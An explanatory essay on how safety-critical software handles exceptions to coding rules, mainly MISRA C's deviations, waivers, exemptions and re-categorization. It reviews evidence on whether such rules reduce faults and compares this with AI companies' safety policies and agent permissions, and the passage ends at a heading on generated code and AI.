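# Waivers and exceptions to safety rules: what AI companies and AI agents can take from safety-critical software

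## Why safety rules need exceptions, and how exceptions can empty a rule

Sooner or later, someone meets a case where following a safety rule is impossible or does more harm than good. An exception is an authorised departure from the rule in such a case. Developers of software for cars, aircraft and spacecraft have long had formal procedures for granting exceptions. AI companies now have their own safety rules and face the same problem.

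A 2014 discussion on the forum of MISRA, the body behind the best-known rules for writing car software, shows how the need for exceptions arises. In *Rule 11.3 Access to registers or memory*, a programmer with the user name barbara.seyfarth (2014) described a program for a small ARM processor that had to access the chip's registers, the fixed locations through which software controls hardware, and test the chip's memory while running. Both tasks require treating a number, the address, as a pointer, which is the C language's term for a reference to a place in memory. Under MISRA's Rule 11.3, programmers should not do this. The programmer tried another way and broke Rule 17.4, on pointer arithmetic, and fixing that broke Rule 11.3 again. By the second day the question was which was the "least problematic violation". MISRA answered two weeks later that departing from the rule would be reasonable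 here, provided somebody recorded and authorised the departure.

The rule is sensible. A number converted to a pointer can point to a badly aligned address, and the C language then places no limit on what the program may do (MathWorks, *MISRA C:2023 Rule 11.4*, which covers a later version of the rule). But software that controls hardware has to specify the hardware's address somehow. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, use this conversion to explain that a MISRA guideline lets programmers do the dangerous thing if they need to, if it is safe in that case, and if they can quickly convince a colleague of both.

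### Coding standards and MISRA C

A coding standard is a set of rules for writing code, stricter than the programming language itself. C needs one more than most languages do. It is the usual choice for the small computers inside other products, because it runs on almost any processor and gives easy access to hardware, but its definition leaves a good deal open. For example, the C language standard doesn't define the result of shifting a 32-bit variable 32 places to the left. If the variable holds the number 1, most people would expect the result to be zero. But Bagnara and colleagues point out that Intel processors since the 286 use only the last five bits of the shift count, so they treat 32 as 0 and leave the 1 where it was. A program that relies on either result may pass its tests on one processor and fail on another.

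The MISRA project (originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association) began in 1990 as part of a British government programme. In 1994 it published guidelines for vehicle software that called for a restricted subset of a programming language. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, two of its members, Ford and Land Rover, then noticed that they were each writing their own rules for C and agreed that a joint publication would serve the industry better. The first edition of MISRA C came out in 1998, written by seven main authors, with comments on a draft from more than 30 outside reviewers in eight countries. Other industries soon adopted it. The current edition dates from March 2025.

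Checking code against well over a hundred guidelines by eye would be slow and unreliable, so developers use static analysis tools, which look for faults or rule violations in code without running it. InformIT's article *Coding Guidelines* is sceptical that most companies' rules have any proven link to faults, but it explains the main attraction of these tools. A check that fails before the program runs is far easier to deal with than one that fails during operation. When a tool reports a problem, the programmer can fix the code or add a suppression, which is a comment or setting that stops the tool from reporting that warning. A suppression does not mean that anyone has approved the code.

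Safety standards call for such rules partly because testing alone is not enough. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in *General Principles of Software Validation* that only the simplest programs can be tested exhaustively. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, list the main standards that mandate or strongly recommend a restricted subset of C for critical software: ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways, IEC 61508 for industry generally, and the FDA's guidance. The FDA's wording is looser than that list suggests, since it tells firms to check their code against whatever coding guidelines they have specified. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that engineers give each part of a car's electronics a risk grade from A to D, and that how strongly the standard recommends a given method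 depends on the grade.

### Safety rules for AI

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published rules for testing its most capable models and protecting against severe harm from them. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies set thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add protections, such as security against theft of the model. Nine of the twelve policies also include conditions for calling off a release. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write one and comply with it.

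Guardrails are technical limits on what an AI model will answer or what an AI agent may do. A common kind is the classifier, a separate model that scores users' requests and the main model's answers as they appear, so that the system can block dangerous ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The same list includes exemptions for trusted users. For example, a vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask a question that the classifier would block.

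An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, often for long stretches without supervision. Its guardrails are mostly permissions, which determine which folders it may change and which commands need a person's approval. Exceptions to these permissions are small and can be very frequent. For example, when the agent reaches a locked folder, it stops and asks for access, and a person clicks yes or no.

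### Five terms and one line of code

Terms for waivers and exceptions vary by industry, so an example helps. A company is building a motor controller. MISRA's pointer rule is advisory, but a project may make it binding, and this one has. A programmer writes a line that converts a fixed number into a pointer to start a timer on the chip.

That line is a *violation* from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone has noticed or approved it. It becomes a *deviation* when the programmer records it with a justification and a technical authority (a qualified person, ideally one who does not answer for the project's schedule or budget) approves it. The line is still a violation, since MISRA (2020) defines a deviation as a violation that has been formally accepted and approved. The approver may also ask for a compensating measure, an extra precaution in return for not following the rule. For hardware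 access, MISRA advises isolating the code from the rest as far as possible. If the same need recurs across projects, the company can write a deviation permit, a pre-agreed description of the case and its conditions that later deviations can cite.

Suppose the customer's contract also rules out such conversions. The company cannot excuse itself from the customer's requirement, so it needs a *waiver*, which is permission from a named authority, perhaps the customer's chief engineer, not to meet the requirement in this case. An *exemption* covers a whole class of cases. For example, the company might decide that the pointer rule does not apply to code that drives hardware, so nobody writing such code has to ask permission. The company could also make a *rule change*, rewriting the rule to allow conversions of fixed hardware addresses, so that the line no longer violates it.

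Deviations, waivers and exemptions are all exceptions, but they leave different records. After a deviation or a waiver, a reviewer can find a record about the specific line of code. After an exemption, the reviewer can find only a decision about a whole category of code, and after a rule change, only the old text, if somebody kept it.

### Four ways a rule loses its effect

MISRA warns that without a disciplined process, the freedom to deviate is easy to abuse. Such abuse eventually hollows out the rule, meaning that the rule is still formally in force but exceptions or edits have removed most of its effect. This can happen in four main ways.

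The most obvious way to empty a rule is to break it without recording the violation. A single suppression comment in the code can keep a violation out of the checking tool's report. Violations can also spread without anyone deciding to allow them. Bagnara and colleagues found that projects new to MISRA checking tend to contain hundreds or thousands of violations of two rules about reserved names. They guess that someone, long ago, thought a leading underscore was good style and others copied it. Many of those projects had never promised to follow MISRA C, so this is evidence of habit more than of concealment, but a project that had promised and never checked could easily accumulate violations in the same way.

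Approvals can become routine. An approver who is close to a deadline and found nothing wrong with the last forty requests may sign the next one without reading it. The process still appears to work from outside, because every form has a signature. One warning sign is a project with approved deviations from dozens of different rules. In MISRA's experience, a compelling reason to deviate arises for only a small number of the rules that allow deviation, so such a project has either very unusual hardware or an approver who no longer rejects requests.

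Some exceptions also never end. Suppose the motor controller's maker moves to a new chip, whose supplier provides a tested function for starting the timer. The reason for the deviation is gone, but the record still shows it as approved, and new programmers copy the old line because it once passed review. MISRA's list of what a deviation record should contain does not include an end date. Each deviation applies to a single project, which limits it somewhat, but code often stays in use after the project ends.

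Lastly, an organisation can edit the rule until nobody needs an exception. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for testing its models. In October 2024, the company disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. This is weak evidence of hollowing out, because the company published both the lapse and its reason, and rushed tests are a real problem. Still, a three-day lapse led to an interval about three months longer, and a test that late would now need no approval or explanation. Such edits are the hardest of these changes to notice, because the organisation complies perfectly afterwards and only a comparison of the old and new texts reveals them.

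### When a rule allows no exceptions

Safety rules still need some exceptions, because if people cannot follow a rule and have no permitted way around it, some of them will hide what they do. Another user of MISRA's forum, adytzul_ac (2009), asked in *Violations of rules 11.1, 11.2, 11.3, 11.4* how to set a pointer to a fixed address in a compliant way. A second member suggested what that member called a cheat, which was to convert the number to a generic pointer first and then to the type the program needs. The program would still do the same thing with the same address. The checking tool gave the same warning anyway, and MISRA later confirmed that the disguised version was still a violation. Both MISRA and the member who had suggested the cheat recommended a deviation. Because deviations were allowed, the programmer could use the address openly after some paperwork. Otherwise, the disguise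 would have been the easiest way to finish the product.

The other danger is that following a rule can do harm. MISRA gives the example of older code with a good track record, where rewriting it to fit the rules may introduce a defect worse than any the rules would prevent. Some rules also get in the way of caution. A careful programmer may add a check for a state that only a hardware fault could produce. By the program's own logic that check can never run, and MISRA has guidelines against such code. Anthropic says the three extra days it took produced better tests, so if it had finished on time, it would have satisfied its policy but learned less about its models. A recorded exception for three days, with the interval left at three months, would have solved that problem as well.

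MISRA handles this by making the exception process part of the standard. No project may break the rules classed as mandatory, but a project can deviate from the others and still call itself compliant if it follows the procedure in MISRA's compliance document. That document has been a mandatory reference for MISRA C since the 2023 edition.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A tool can check most coding rules. Bagnara and colleagues counted 40 guidelines out of 173 that depend on what the program does when it runs, and for those a tool must sometimes return "possibly". For most of the others it can return yes or no, for example on whether every switch statement (C's way of choosing among several branches) has a default branch. No comparable tool can settle whether a model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical weapon. Anthropic says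 in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies on arguments instead, and accepts that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good one. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This changes where abuse can happen. Everyone can agree that a pointer conversion violates the rule and argue about whether to allow it. But if a company concludes that its model never crossed an AI threshold, there is no violation to record and no exception to refuse. Permissions for AI agents are much closer to coding rules in this respect, because software can detect whether an agent wrote to a locked folder.

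AI rules are also new. MISRA C has had six editions and revisions in 27 years, and its users have learned in that time that most deviations fit a few familiar situations, which is why permits work. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to July 2026, or about one every four months. Several of the edits were minor, and frequent revision is reasonable when AI changes this fast, but it leaves little time to learn which exceptions are normal.

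AI companies also write their own safety policies, whereas a working group drawn from across the industry writes the MISRA rules. A carmaker that finds a MISRA rule inconvenient can ask for a deviation or try to persuade the group to change the rule, while an AI company can rewrite its own policy. Companies write the text even under the California law, which obliges large developers to comply with their policies.

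## Whether mandatory coding rules reduce defects

A strict exception process is worth the effort only if the rule behind it prevents defects. Most coding rules began as the opinion of experienced programmers, and few researchers have compared them with records of actual faults. Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen did so for MISRA C in the late 2000s and found that violations of only a few of its rules helped locate faults.

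### Two projects at NXP

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied TV on Mobile, a project at the chip company NXP. It consisted of about 91,000 lines of C driver software for a small card that let a phone receive digital television. The team had not followed any coding standard, which helped the researchers because a team that enforced MISRA C would have removed the violations before anyone could see whether they mattered.

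NXP's records linked each repair to the lines of code it changed. Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA C checker on 214 versions of the software, from August 2006 to the end of the project in June 2007, and compared the violations with the faults in the team's problem reports. They found violations of 72 of the 141 rules in the 2004 edition, so the study has no data on the other 69.

Their first method used only timing. For each version, they divided the number of violations and the number of open faults by the amount of code, then checked whether the two figures rose and fell together. In the early months, when the team was mostly adding features, no rule showed a significant relation. In the later months, when the team was mostly repairing faults, 40 rules showed a positive correlation, 9 showed a negative one and 23 showed none.

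The positive correlations for 40 of the 72 rules are weak evidence, because they show only that violations and faults tended to rise and fall together. Three of the 40 rules had a single violation each in the whole history, and 17 have the same correlation to two decimal places, probably because their violations stayed in the code while the program grew. Violations per line then fell steadily whatever the rule was about, and faults were falling in the same months. The negative correlations for nine rules also mean little, because everyday changes kept adding violations of those rules and repairs seldom removed them.

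In the second method, which also used location, Boogerd and Moonen followed every violation from version to version. A violation counted as a hit if a programmer changed or deleted its line to repair a fault, and as a false alarm if the line changed for another reason or survived to the end of the project. About 17% of all lines in the project's history were involved in a repair at some point, so picking lines at random would give a hit rate of about 17%. The rules did worse, with hit rates of 7% for violations of the 40 positively correlated rules and 3% or 4% for violations of the others.

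Taken one at a time, nine rules did better than chance by a margin that Boogerd and Moonen call significant, and 29 had no hits. Both counts are uncertain because many of the rules had few violations. Four of the nine had only two violations each, one of which was a hit, and two lines picked at random would do at least that well 31% of the time. Of the 29 rules without a hit, 16 had fewer than ten violations. Even if 15% of a rule's violations were hits on average, a sample of seven would contain none about one time in three. The study gives stronger evidence about rules that the programmers broke often. For example, they broke the one-exit-per-function rule 402 times, and 2% of those violations were hits.

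Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the work on a larger and more mature program, a component of NXP's television software. Nearly a third of its lines contained a violation, and one rule accounted for 83% of all violations. Only 17% of the files changed during the ten-month study. A rule could therefore seem to predict faults just because its violations were in files that people were working on, so the researchers also tested each rule within the changed files alone. This test eliminated eighteen of the rules that had seemed to predict faults better than chance, leaving ten.

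| | TV on Mobile | Television component |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | 214 | about 40 |
| Rules with at least one violation | 72 of 141 | 88 of 141 |
| Positive correlation over time | 40 rules | 10 rules in the text, 15 in the table of results |
| Negative correlation over time | 9 rules | 15 rules |
| Better than chance at locating faults | 9 rules | 10 rules |
| No hits at all | 29 rules | about half the rules |

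In the television component, the files with the most violations overall did not have the most faults. Violations of the ten successful rules were weakly related to faults, explaining 5% of the variation between files in the first release and 11% in a later one. A file with no violations of these rules could still have faults.

Most of the successful rules differed between the two projects. Boogerd and Moonen write that only Rule 8.1, on declaring functions properly, appears on both lists, but their tables also put Rule 12.13 on both, which discourages programmers from changing a variable in the middle of a larger expression. Rule 11.3, the pointer rule that troubled the programmer on MISRA's forum, did badly in the first project, with a negative correlation and 5% hits, but was one of the ten successful rules in the second. The results differed even though the two teams worked for the same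 company with similar processes and some developers moved between projects, so a rule's record in one program is a poor guide to its record in the next.

An architect on the television project recognised three of the ten rules as related to known faults. All three were about converting between types of number, and the team was already correcting violations of them. In the architect's experience, breaking the other seven rules was less harmful.

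These studies can't settle whether the rules work. Some hits are accidental, since a repair may touch lines that had nothing to do with the fault. Some useful warnings count as false alarms, because a programmer may repair a fault by adding a missing check on a new line and leave the flagged line unchanged. The studies also cover only faults found within a year or so, so a rule against code that works on one processor but would fail on another gets no credit until somebody moves the program. Both teams had written their code without the standard, so the results tell us about cleaning up existing code and much less about following the rules from the first line.

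### Hatton's criticism and MISRA's answer

The computer scientist Les Hatton had reached a harsher verdict by a different method in *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (2005), which starts from earlier measurements of commercial C programs. On average, these programs contain about eight detectable faults of a kind known to cause failures in every 1,000 lines. If a standard produces far more warnings than that, most must be false alarms, and programmers will have trouble finding the real faults among them.

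Hatton ran checkers for the 1998 and 2004 editions of MISRA C over seven commercial packages totaling about 135,000 lines, including an engine management system and a satellite communication system. Even if MISRA C detected all eight faults, the 1998 edition would give about 50 false alarms for each real fault. The 2004 edition was supposed to fix this, and it reduced the number to about 35, but some of its new rules added false alarms. Hatton complains, for example, that storing 1.5 in a single-precision variable breaks the rules, although the conversion is entirely safe. He concluded that both editions, applied as written, were "far too noisy to be of any real use".

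The weak point is the figure of eight, which is an average from other programs. Hatton did not check which warnings in these seven packages were real faults. Boogerd and Moonen did check the warnings in the software they studied, and one of their results conflicts with Hatton's. Of the rules in the 2004 edition, Hatton found that Rule 10.1, on automatic conversions between types of integer, produced the most warnings. In NXP's television component it was one of the ten successful rules, and 15% of its violations in changed files were hits. So a rule can produce many warnings and still be one of the more useful ones.

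Hatton had also published a rival set of rules, based on measured faults, but gave MISRA C credit too. AdaCore, a maker of programming tools, cites an earlier comparison by Hatton in which MISRA C was the only standard to concentrate on avoiding errors, while ten typical C standards also enforced style. MISRA C's first rule forbids breaking the definition of the C language, which five of the seven packages did in ways their compilers had missed.

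Bagnara and colleagues, one of whom belongs to MISRA's working group, have since defended the standard on grounds that bear on Hatton's objection, though they don't answer Hatton by name. They argue that people who count false alarms misunderstand the purpose of MISRA C. It is meant to prevent errors, which they say has little in common with searching for bugs, so even a harmless violation is worth having a colleague review.

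Their example is the rule against reading a variable before the program has given it a value. An advanced tool might prove that a complicated function never does this, which would be enough for someone looking only for bugs. But the next programmer has to confirm it by reading the code, and Bagnara and colleagues think the code should be simpler if that takes more than about a minute per variable. Hatton did not measure the benefit of making code easier to check, nor did Boogerd and Moonen, and Bagnara and colleagues offer no measurement of it either.

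Andrew Banks, who chaired the working group at the time, made a similar point in a mailing-list exchange about their paper. Banks wrote that the guidance helps people prevent the causes of problems instead of fixing the problems later. Sherwood (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, replied that this was still only about the reliability of components, and doubted that the safety of a whole system should rest on it. Another contributor to the thread recalled that the drafters of the 1998 edition had looked for empirical evidence and had dropped three of the contributor's own proposals as a result, including one to give every variable a value as soon as the program declares it. That account contradicts Hatton's suspicion that the drafters simply wrote down whatever seemed a good idea.

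The two sides agree about exceptions. Hatton criticizes the standard in its "unadulterated" form, but says that careful, selective deviation could recover some of its value. A member of the working group, writing in Phaedrus Systems' *Misra C lifebelt*, complained that "100% MISRA C compliance" had become a box to tick in audits, and took this as a sign that the auditors did not understand the standard. Both would think that a customer who demands zero deviations makes the software worse.

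### When removing a violation makes things worse

Hatton's most serious charge is that full compliance can add faults, because every edit to a program is a chance to break it. Suppose a checker reports *N* violations in existing code. Each violation hides a fault with probability *p*, and editing the line removes that fault if it is there. Each edit introduces a new fault with probability *q*. Before the clean-up, the expected number of faults in those places is *Np*, and afterwards it is *Nq*. Compliance lowers the expected number of faults only when

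*p* > *q*.

The number of violations cancels out. A bigger clean-up only makes the gain or the loss bigger.

Hatton's own formula is equivalent. If a checker reports *f* real faults and *g* false alarms, the chance that a given warning is real is *f*/(*f* + *g*), which is *p*. With 50 false alarms for each real fault, *p* is about 2%, and with 35 it is about 2.8%. On Hatton's numbers, complying with every rule helps only if fewer than two or three edits in a hundred introduce a new fault.

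The table works through a clean-up of 1,000 violations. All the probabilities in it are made up for illustration.

| Case | *p* | *q* | Faults before | Faults after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rule, easy edit | 10% | 2% | 100 | 20 | 80 fewer |
| Useful rule, risky edit | 10% | 15% | 100 | 150 | 50 more |
| Weak rule, easy edit | 1% | 0.2% | 10 | 2 | 8 fewer |
| Weak rule, risky edit | 1% | 15% | 10 | 150 | 140 more |

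Exceptions help in real projects because the rules differ in *p*. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 of the 1,000 violations break a rule with a *p* of 25%, the other 900 break rules with a *p* of 1%, and *q* is 5% for all of them. The code starts with 34 hidden faults. If the team edits everything, the code will have 50. If the team edits only the first 100 and approves deviations for the rest, the code will have 14.

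The usual estimate of *q* comes from a 1984 paper by E. N. Adams in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, which found that about 15% of corrections introduced a new fault. Hatton relies on this estimate, as do Boogerd and Moonen. At 15%, 61 of the 72 rules in the TV on Mobile project fail the test, and Boogerd and Moonen concluded that full compliance might well have made that software less reliable. For the television component, they measured the share of the project's newly written lines that turned out to be faulty, and only the ten successful rules significantly exceeded that rate.

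Neither estimate fits compliance edits well. Adams counted corrections of faults, which have to change what the program does, while many compliance edits are meant to leave its behavior unchanged. One of the noisiest rules on Hatton's list requires braces around the body of every loop and every "if" statement, and adding them is unlikely to break anything. Rewriting a function with five exits so that it has one is much riskier. Boogerd and Moonen acknowledge that removing violations may be safer than an average change, but point out that about half the rules in their second project had no hits. For those rules, on their data, any *q* above zero is too high.

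The condition also gives all faults equal weight, and it applies only to code that already exists. A programmer who follows a rule from the start has nothing to edit, so *q* hardly matters. Following the rule still takes effort and attention, and Hatton argues that a rule with no link to failures distracts programmers from more important things, such as whether the algorithm is right.

### Toyota's engine software

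People often cite Toyota as proof that breaking coding rules is dangerous. In 2010, after reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the company's electronic throttle control. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, published in 2011, has a 134-page appendix on the software. In 2013 Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert, testified against Toyota in a lawsuit over a crash.

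According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy, NASA checked the parts of the code it could see against 35 MISRA rules and found 7,134 violations, while Barr checked the code against the 2004 edition and found 81,514. The consultancy also repeats an industry rule of thumb that every 30 violations bring three minor bugs and one major one.

That rule of thumb gives inconsistent and implausible estimates. It would predict about 240 major bugs in Toyota's software from NASA's count of violations and about 2,700 from Barr's. The difference comes mostly from how many rules each of them checked and how much of the code they saw. NXP's television component had more than 100,000 violations in every release, which would mean over 3,000 major bugs. For most of the project, its developers had between 20 and 40 known faults open at a time. Some faults were surely still undiscovered, but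 thousands of major ones are very unlikely in a product that NXP tested heavily before shipping.

A count of violations also can't separate the effect of the missing rules from the effects of other problems. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, Toyota's internal standard used only 11 MISRA rules, and the code broke five of those. Barr also found about 11,000 global variables (data that any part of the program can change), poor code reviews and no system for tracking bugs. A company that works like this will probably have both many violations and many faults, whether or not the violations cause the faults.

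Barr has better evidence about one rule. MISRA C forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself. Each call uses more of the stack, a fixed area of memory for work in progress. EEJournal (2013) explains that Toyota's code used recursion and that its processor had no hardware to detect a stack overflow. An overflow could then corrupt other data unnoticed. Barr calculated that the stack could be 94% full before any recursion, whereas Toyota had told NASA the figure was 41%.

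Unlike a count of violations, this mechanism shows how breaking the rule could lead to a failure. Showing that it caused a crash would also require evidence that the stack overflowed in that car at that moment, and that the overflow opened the throttle. NASA's team leader, Michael Kirsch, told Tech Briefs that the agency had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations. That doesn't prove there was none, particularly as NASA had seen only part of the code and had the wrong figure for the stack. Still, the violations are evidence of careless engineering, not of what caused any particular crash.

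### A rule with strong evidence

Memory safety has a much better record. A program is memory-safe if it can't read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use. In C, the programmer is responsible for this. In Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, the compiler rejects code it can't verify as memory-safe, unless the programmer puts the risky operation in a block marked "unsafe".

Google began writing new parts of its Android operating system in Rust instead of C and C++. The security company ThreatDown, relaying Google's figures, reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so an increase in other flaws does not fully explain the smaller share. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

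The difference between programming languages is larger. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust vulnerability never reached a public release. The code could write past the end of its buffer, but Android's memory allocator turned the error into a crash, which helped the developers notice it.

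The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because attackers and researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the C code. But the gap is too large for that to explain. Even if a hundred more such flaws were still hidden in the Rust code, it would have about 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

The rule did not slow the developers down either. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes were in review for about 25% less time, and developers withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

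Rust also needs exceptions, for much the same reasons as MISRA C. Vander Stoep says that a ban on unsafe code would not work in an operating system, which has to control hardware and call code in other languages. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as flawed as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but they contain far fewer. Vander Stoep isn't certain why, but suggests three reasons: an unsafe block switches off only a few of the compiler's checks, programmers wrap it in a small, safe interface, and reviewers look at it more closely.

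The last reason depends on the exception being visible. Anyone can search for the word "unsafe" and count the results. C has no such marker, and a dangerous pointer conversion looks much like a harmless one. The word marks where the exception is but doesn't show that anybody checked the reasoning behind it.

Some of that reasoning is wrong. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to look for misplaced trust in unsafe code and found memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. A program with no unsafe block of its own could trigger some of these bugs. Nearly every Rust program uses these libraries, so one bad exception there can affect many programmers who followed the rule. The bugs are a reason to treat 0.2 per million lines as a count of what people have found so far, though they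 do not overturn Google's figures.

### Matching strictness to evidence

The evidence for a rule should determine how hard it is to get a waiver or deviation. Memory safety justifies a compiler that rejects violations and a close review of every exception. For a rule with no known link to failures, a short written reason is enough, and a team may do better to drop the rule than to collect hundreds of signatures for it. MISRA's rule categories, which determine who may approve what, partly allow for this. With old code, "the edit is riskier than the violation" can be a good reason for an exception, but the person asking should have to explain why the edit is riskier, since someone who just doesn't want to do the work could give the same reason.

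A team can't learn from published studies which of its rules matter, because results differed so much between two projects at one company. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that long-running projects start with a small set of rules that suit the product, track which violations occur on lines that are later repaired, and add rules that prove useful. A team that links its repairs to its code changes already has most of the data it needs for this.

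But companies should not rely on hit rates alone, because some failures are too rare and too serious to wait for. NXP's television component violated the ban on recursion 18 times, and none of the violations was a hit. On that record, a television maker could reasonably let programmers use recursion with little paperwork. In a car's throttle control, though, if the processor can't catch an overflowing stack, the risk that recursion will cause an overflow is reason enough to make exceptions very hard to get.

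## Which rules may be broken, and who may approve it

How hard it should be to break a rule depends on the product. A rule against recursion, for example, should be harder to break in a car's throttle control than in a television. MISRA gives every guideline a category, which determines whether a project may violate the guideline and what paperwork a violation needs. Because products differ, each project can change some of these categories before work starts.

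### MISRA's categories

No project may violate a *mandatory* guideline. A project may violate a *required* guideline only with a deviation, which has to set clear restrictions and precautions. Projects should follow an *advisory* guideline as far as is reasonably practical. Programmers still have to identify violations, but nobody has to approve them.

According to SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, the current edition has 223 guidelines: 22 mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory. A project may violate the required and advisory guidelines, about nine in ten of the total, under some conditions. MISRA introduced the mandatory category in the 2012 edition. PVS-Studio's *MISRA Coding Standards and Compliance* (2025) gives one example of a mandatory rule, which forbids using the value of an uninitialized variable. It is hard to think of a good reason to break that rule.

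A violation has to be found before anyone can approve it, so MISRA asks the supplier for an enforcement plan that lists the compiler, tool or manual review that will check each guideline. It also asks for evidence that each tool can detect the violations assigned to it. SciTools' tool checks 207 of the 223 guidelines, so a team that uses it needs another tool or a human reviewer for the other 16. If the team forgets those 16, there will be no warnings or deviation requests for them, and the team will appear to follow them better than the rest.

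### The re-categorization plan

MISRA assumes that software has a buyer, which it calls the acquirer, and a supplier. They may be two companies or two departments of one company. At the start of a project, they agree on a re-categorization plan, a table that gives each guideline's original category and the category it will have in this project. The plan can also use a fourth category, *disapplied*, for advisory guidelines that the project will ignore altogether. MISRA permits these moves:

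| MISRA's category | Mandatory | Required | Advisory | Disapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | unchanged | no | no | no |
| Required | yes | unchanged | no | no |
| Advisory | yes | yes | unchanged | yes |

A project can make a required guideline stricter but never less strict. If it could relax the guideline, programmers could violate it as often as they liked without recording a deviation, and the supplier could still advertise the software as MISRA compliant.

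A project can make an advisory guideline stricter or disapply it. In the motor controller described earlier, the project had raised the pointer rule from advisory to required, so the programmer needed approval to convert a fixed number into a pointer. If the rule had stayed advisory, the programmer would only have had to identify the line as a violation. If the project had disapplied the rule, nobody would have checked for such lines. Disapplying a guideline is therefore an exemption, which leaves a written reason in the plan and an entry in the supplier's summary at the end of the project, but no record of individual violations.

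Software can enforce part of this. PVS-Studio's reporting tool reads the plan from a text file, and if the file demotes a guideline in a way MISRA forbids, the tool gives an error message and produces no compliance report. But the tool counts a violation as a deviation when a programmer marks the warning as a false alarm. MISRA distinguishes the two, because a false alarm is a warning about code that obeys the rule. The tool can't check whether a technical authority approved anything, so it may report a project as compliant because a programmer dismissed all the warnings about required rules.

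### Why most required rules could be mandatory

MISRA concludes that a project could treat a high proportion of required guidelines as mandatory, since compelling reasons to deviate from most of them are rare. This would prevent abuse, and it would also save work because programmers would stop asking for deviations they were never going to get, and the approver would have more time for the rest. MISRA says a project should do this only after careful investigation and in light of experience.

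The advice suits new code better than old code. A programmer who knows from the start that a rule is mandatory can usually write code that complies with it. In existing code, the team must fix every violation of a mandatory rule, even where the edit is more likely to add a fault than to remove one. For example, MISRA classed the one-exit-per-function rule as required in 2004. If NXP had made it mandatory late in the TV on Mobile project, the team would have had to restructure hundreds of functions for little benefit. MISRA demoted the rule to advisory in 2012.

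A rule that a project has itself made mandatory is also less final than one MISRA made mandatory, because the stricter category is a commitment to the buyer. If the buyer agrees to change the rule back to required, the supplier can deviate from it and still claim compliance, since that claim depends on MISRA's original category.

### Code from outside the project

Few teams write all the code in their projects. MISRA calls the rest *adopted code*, which includes libraries, operating systems, drivers from chip makers, code from earlier products and automatically generated code. The team often can't change this code and may not have the source.

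For adopted code, MISRA considers separately whether the developers made it safe enough and whether they followed MISRA's guidelines. A mathematics library may be well tested and still violate dozens of guidelines, or it may comply with them and still give wrong answers.

Because the team can't rewrite adopted code, MISRA allows a separate, usually more lenient, re-categorization plan for it. A guideline that the project raised from required to mandatory for its own code can stay required for a library, which allows deviations for the library's violations. Someone still has to review every violation. If the code's developers never meant to follow MISRA, the justification may be simply that the code is adopted and that the violation does not compromise safety or security. No plan can make code compliant if it violates a guideline that MISRA itself made mandatory.

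The boundary between a project's own code and adopted code is not always clear. MISRA gives the example of a supplier's file that defines a shorthand for testing whether a value is nonzero. The definition breaks no rule, but using it on a pointer violates a guideline about comparing pointers with the number zero, and the checking tool reports the violation in the programmer's own file. Two components can also violate a guideline together even though each complies on its own, for instance if both define a function with the same name. The project then has to decide who will request the deviation.

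At the end, the supplier writes a compliance summary with one entry for each guideline. A mandatory guideline can only be "compliant". A required one can be "compliant" or have "deviations", and an advisory one can also have unapproved "violations" or be "disapplied". If different parts of the software had different plans, the supplier must report the weakest level found in any part. For example, if a team enforced an advisory guideline in its own code but disapplied it for one small library, the supplier must list the guideline as "disapplied".

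This stops a supplier from presenting its best code as typical of the whole product. But the entry reads the same whether the unchecked part is one small library or most of the software. MISRA suggests keeping a separate summary for each plan and combining them at the end. A buyer who wants to know where the weak parts are should ask for the separate summaries.

### Generated code and AI

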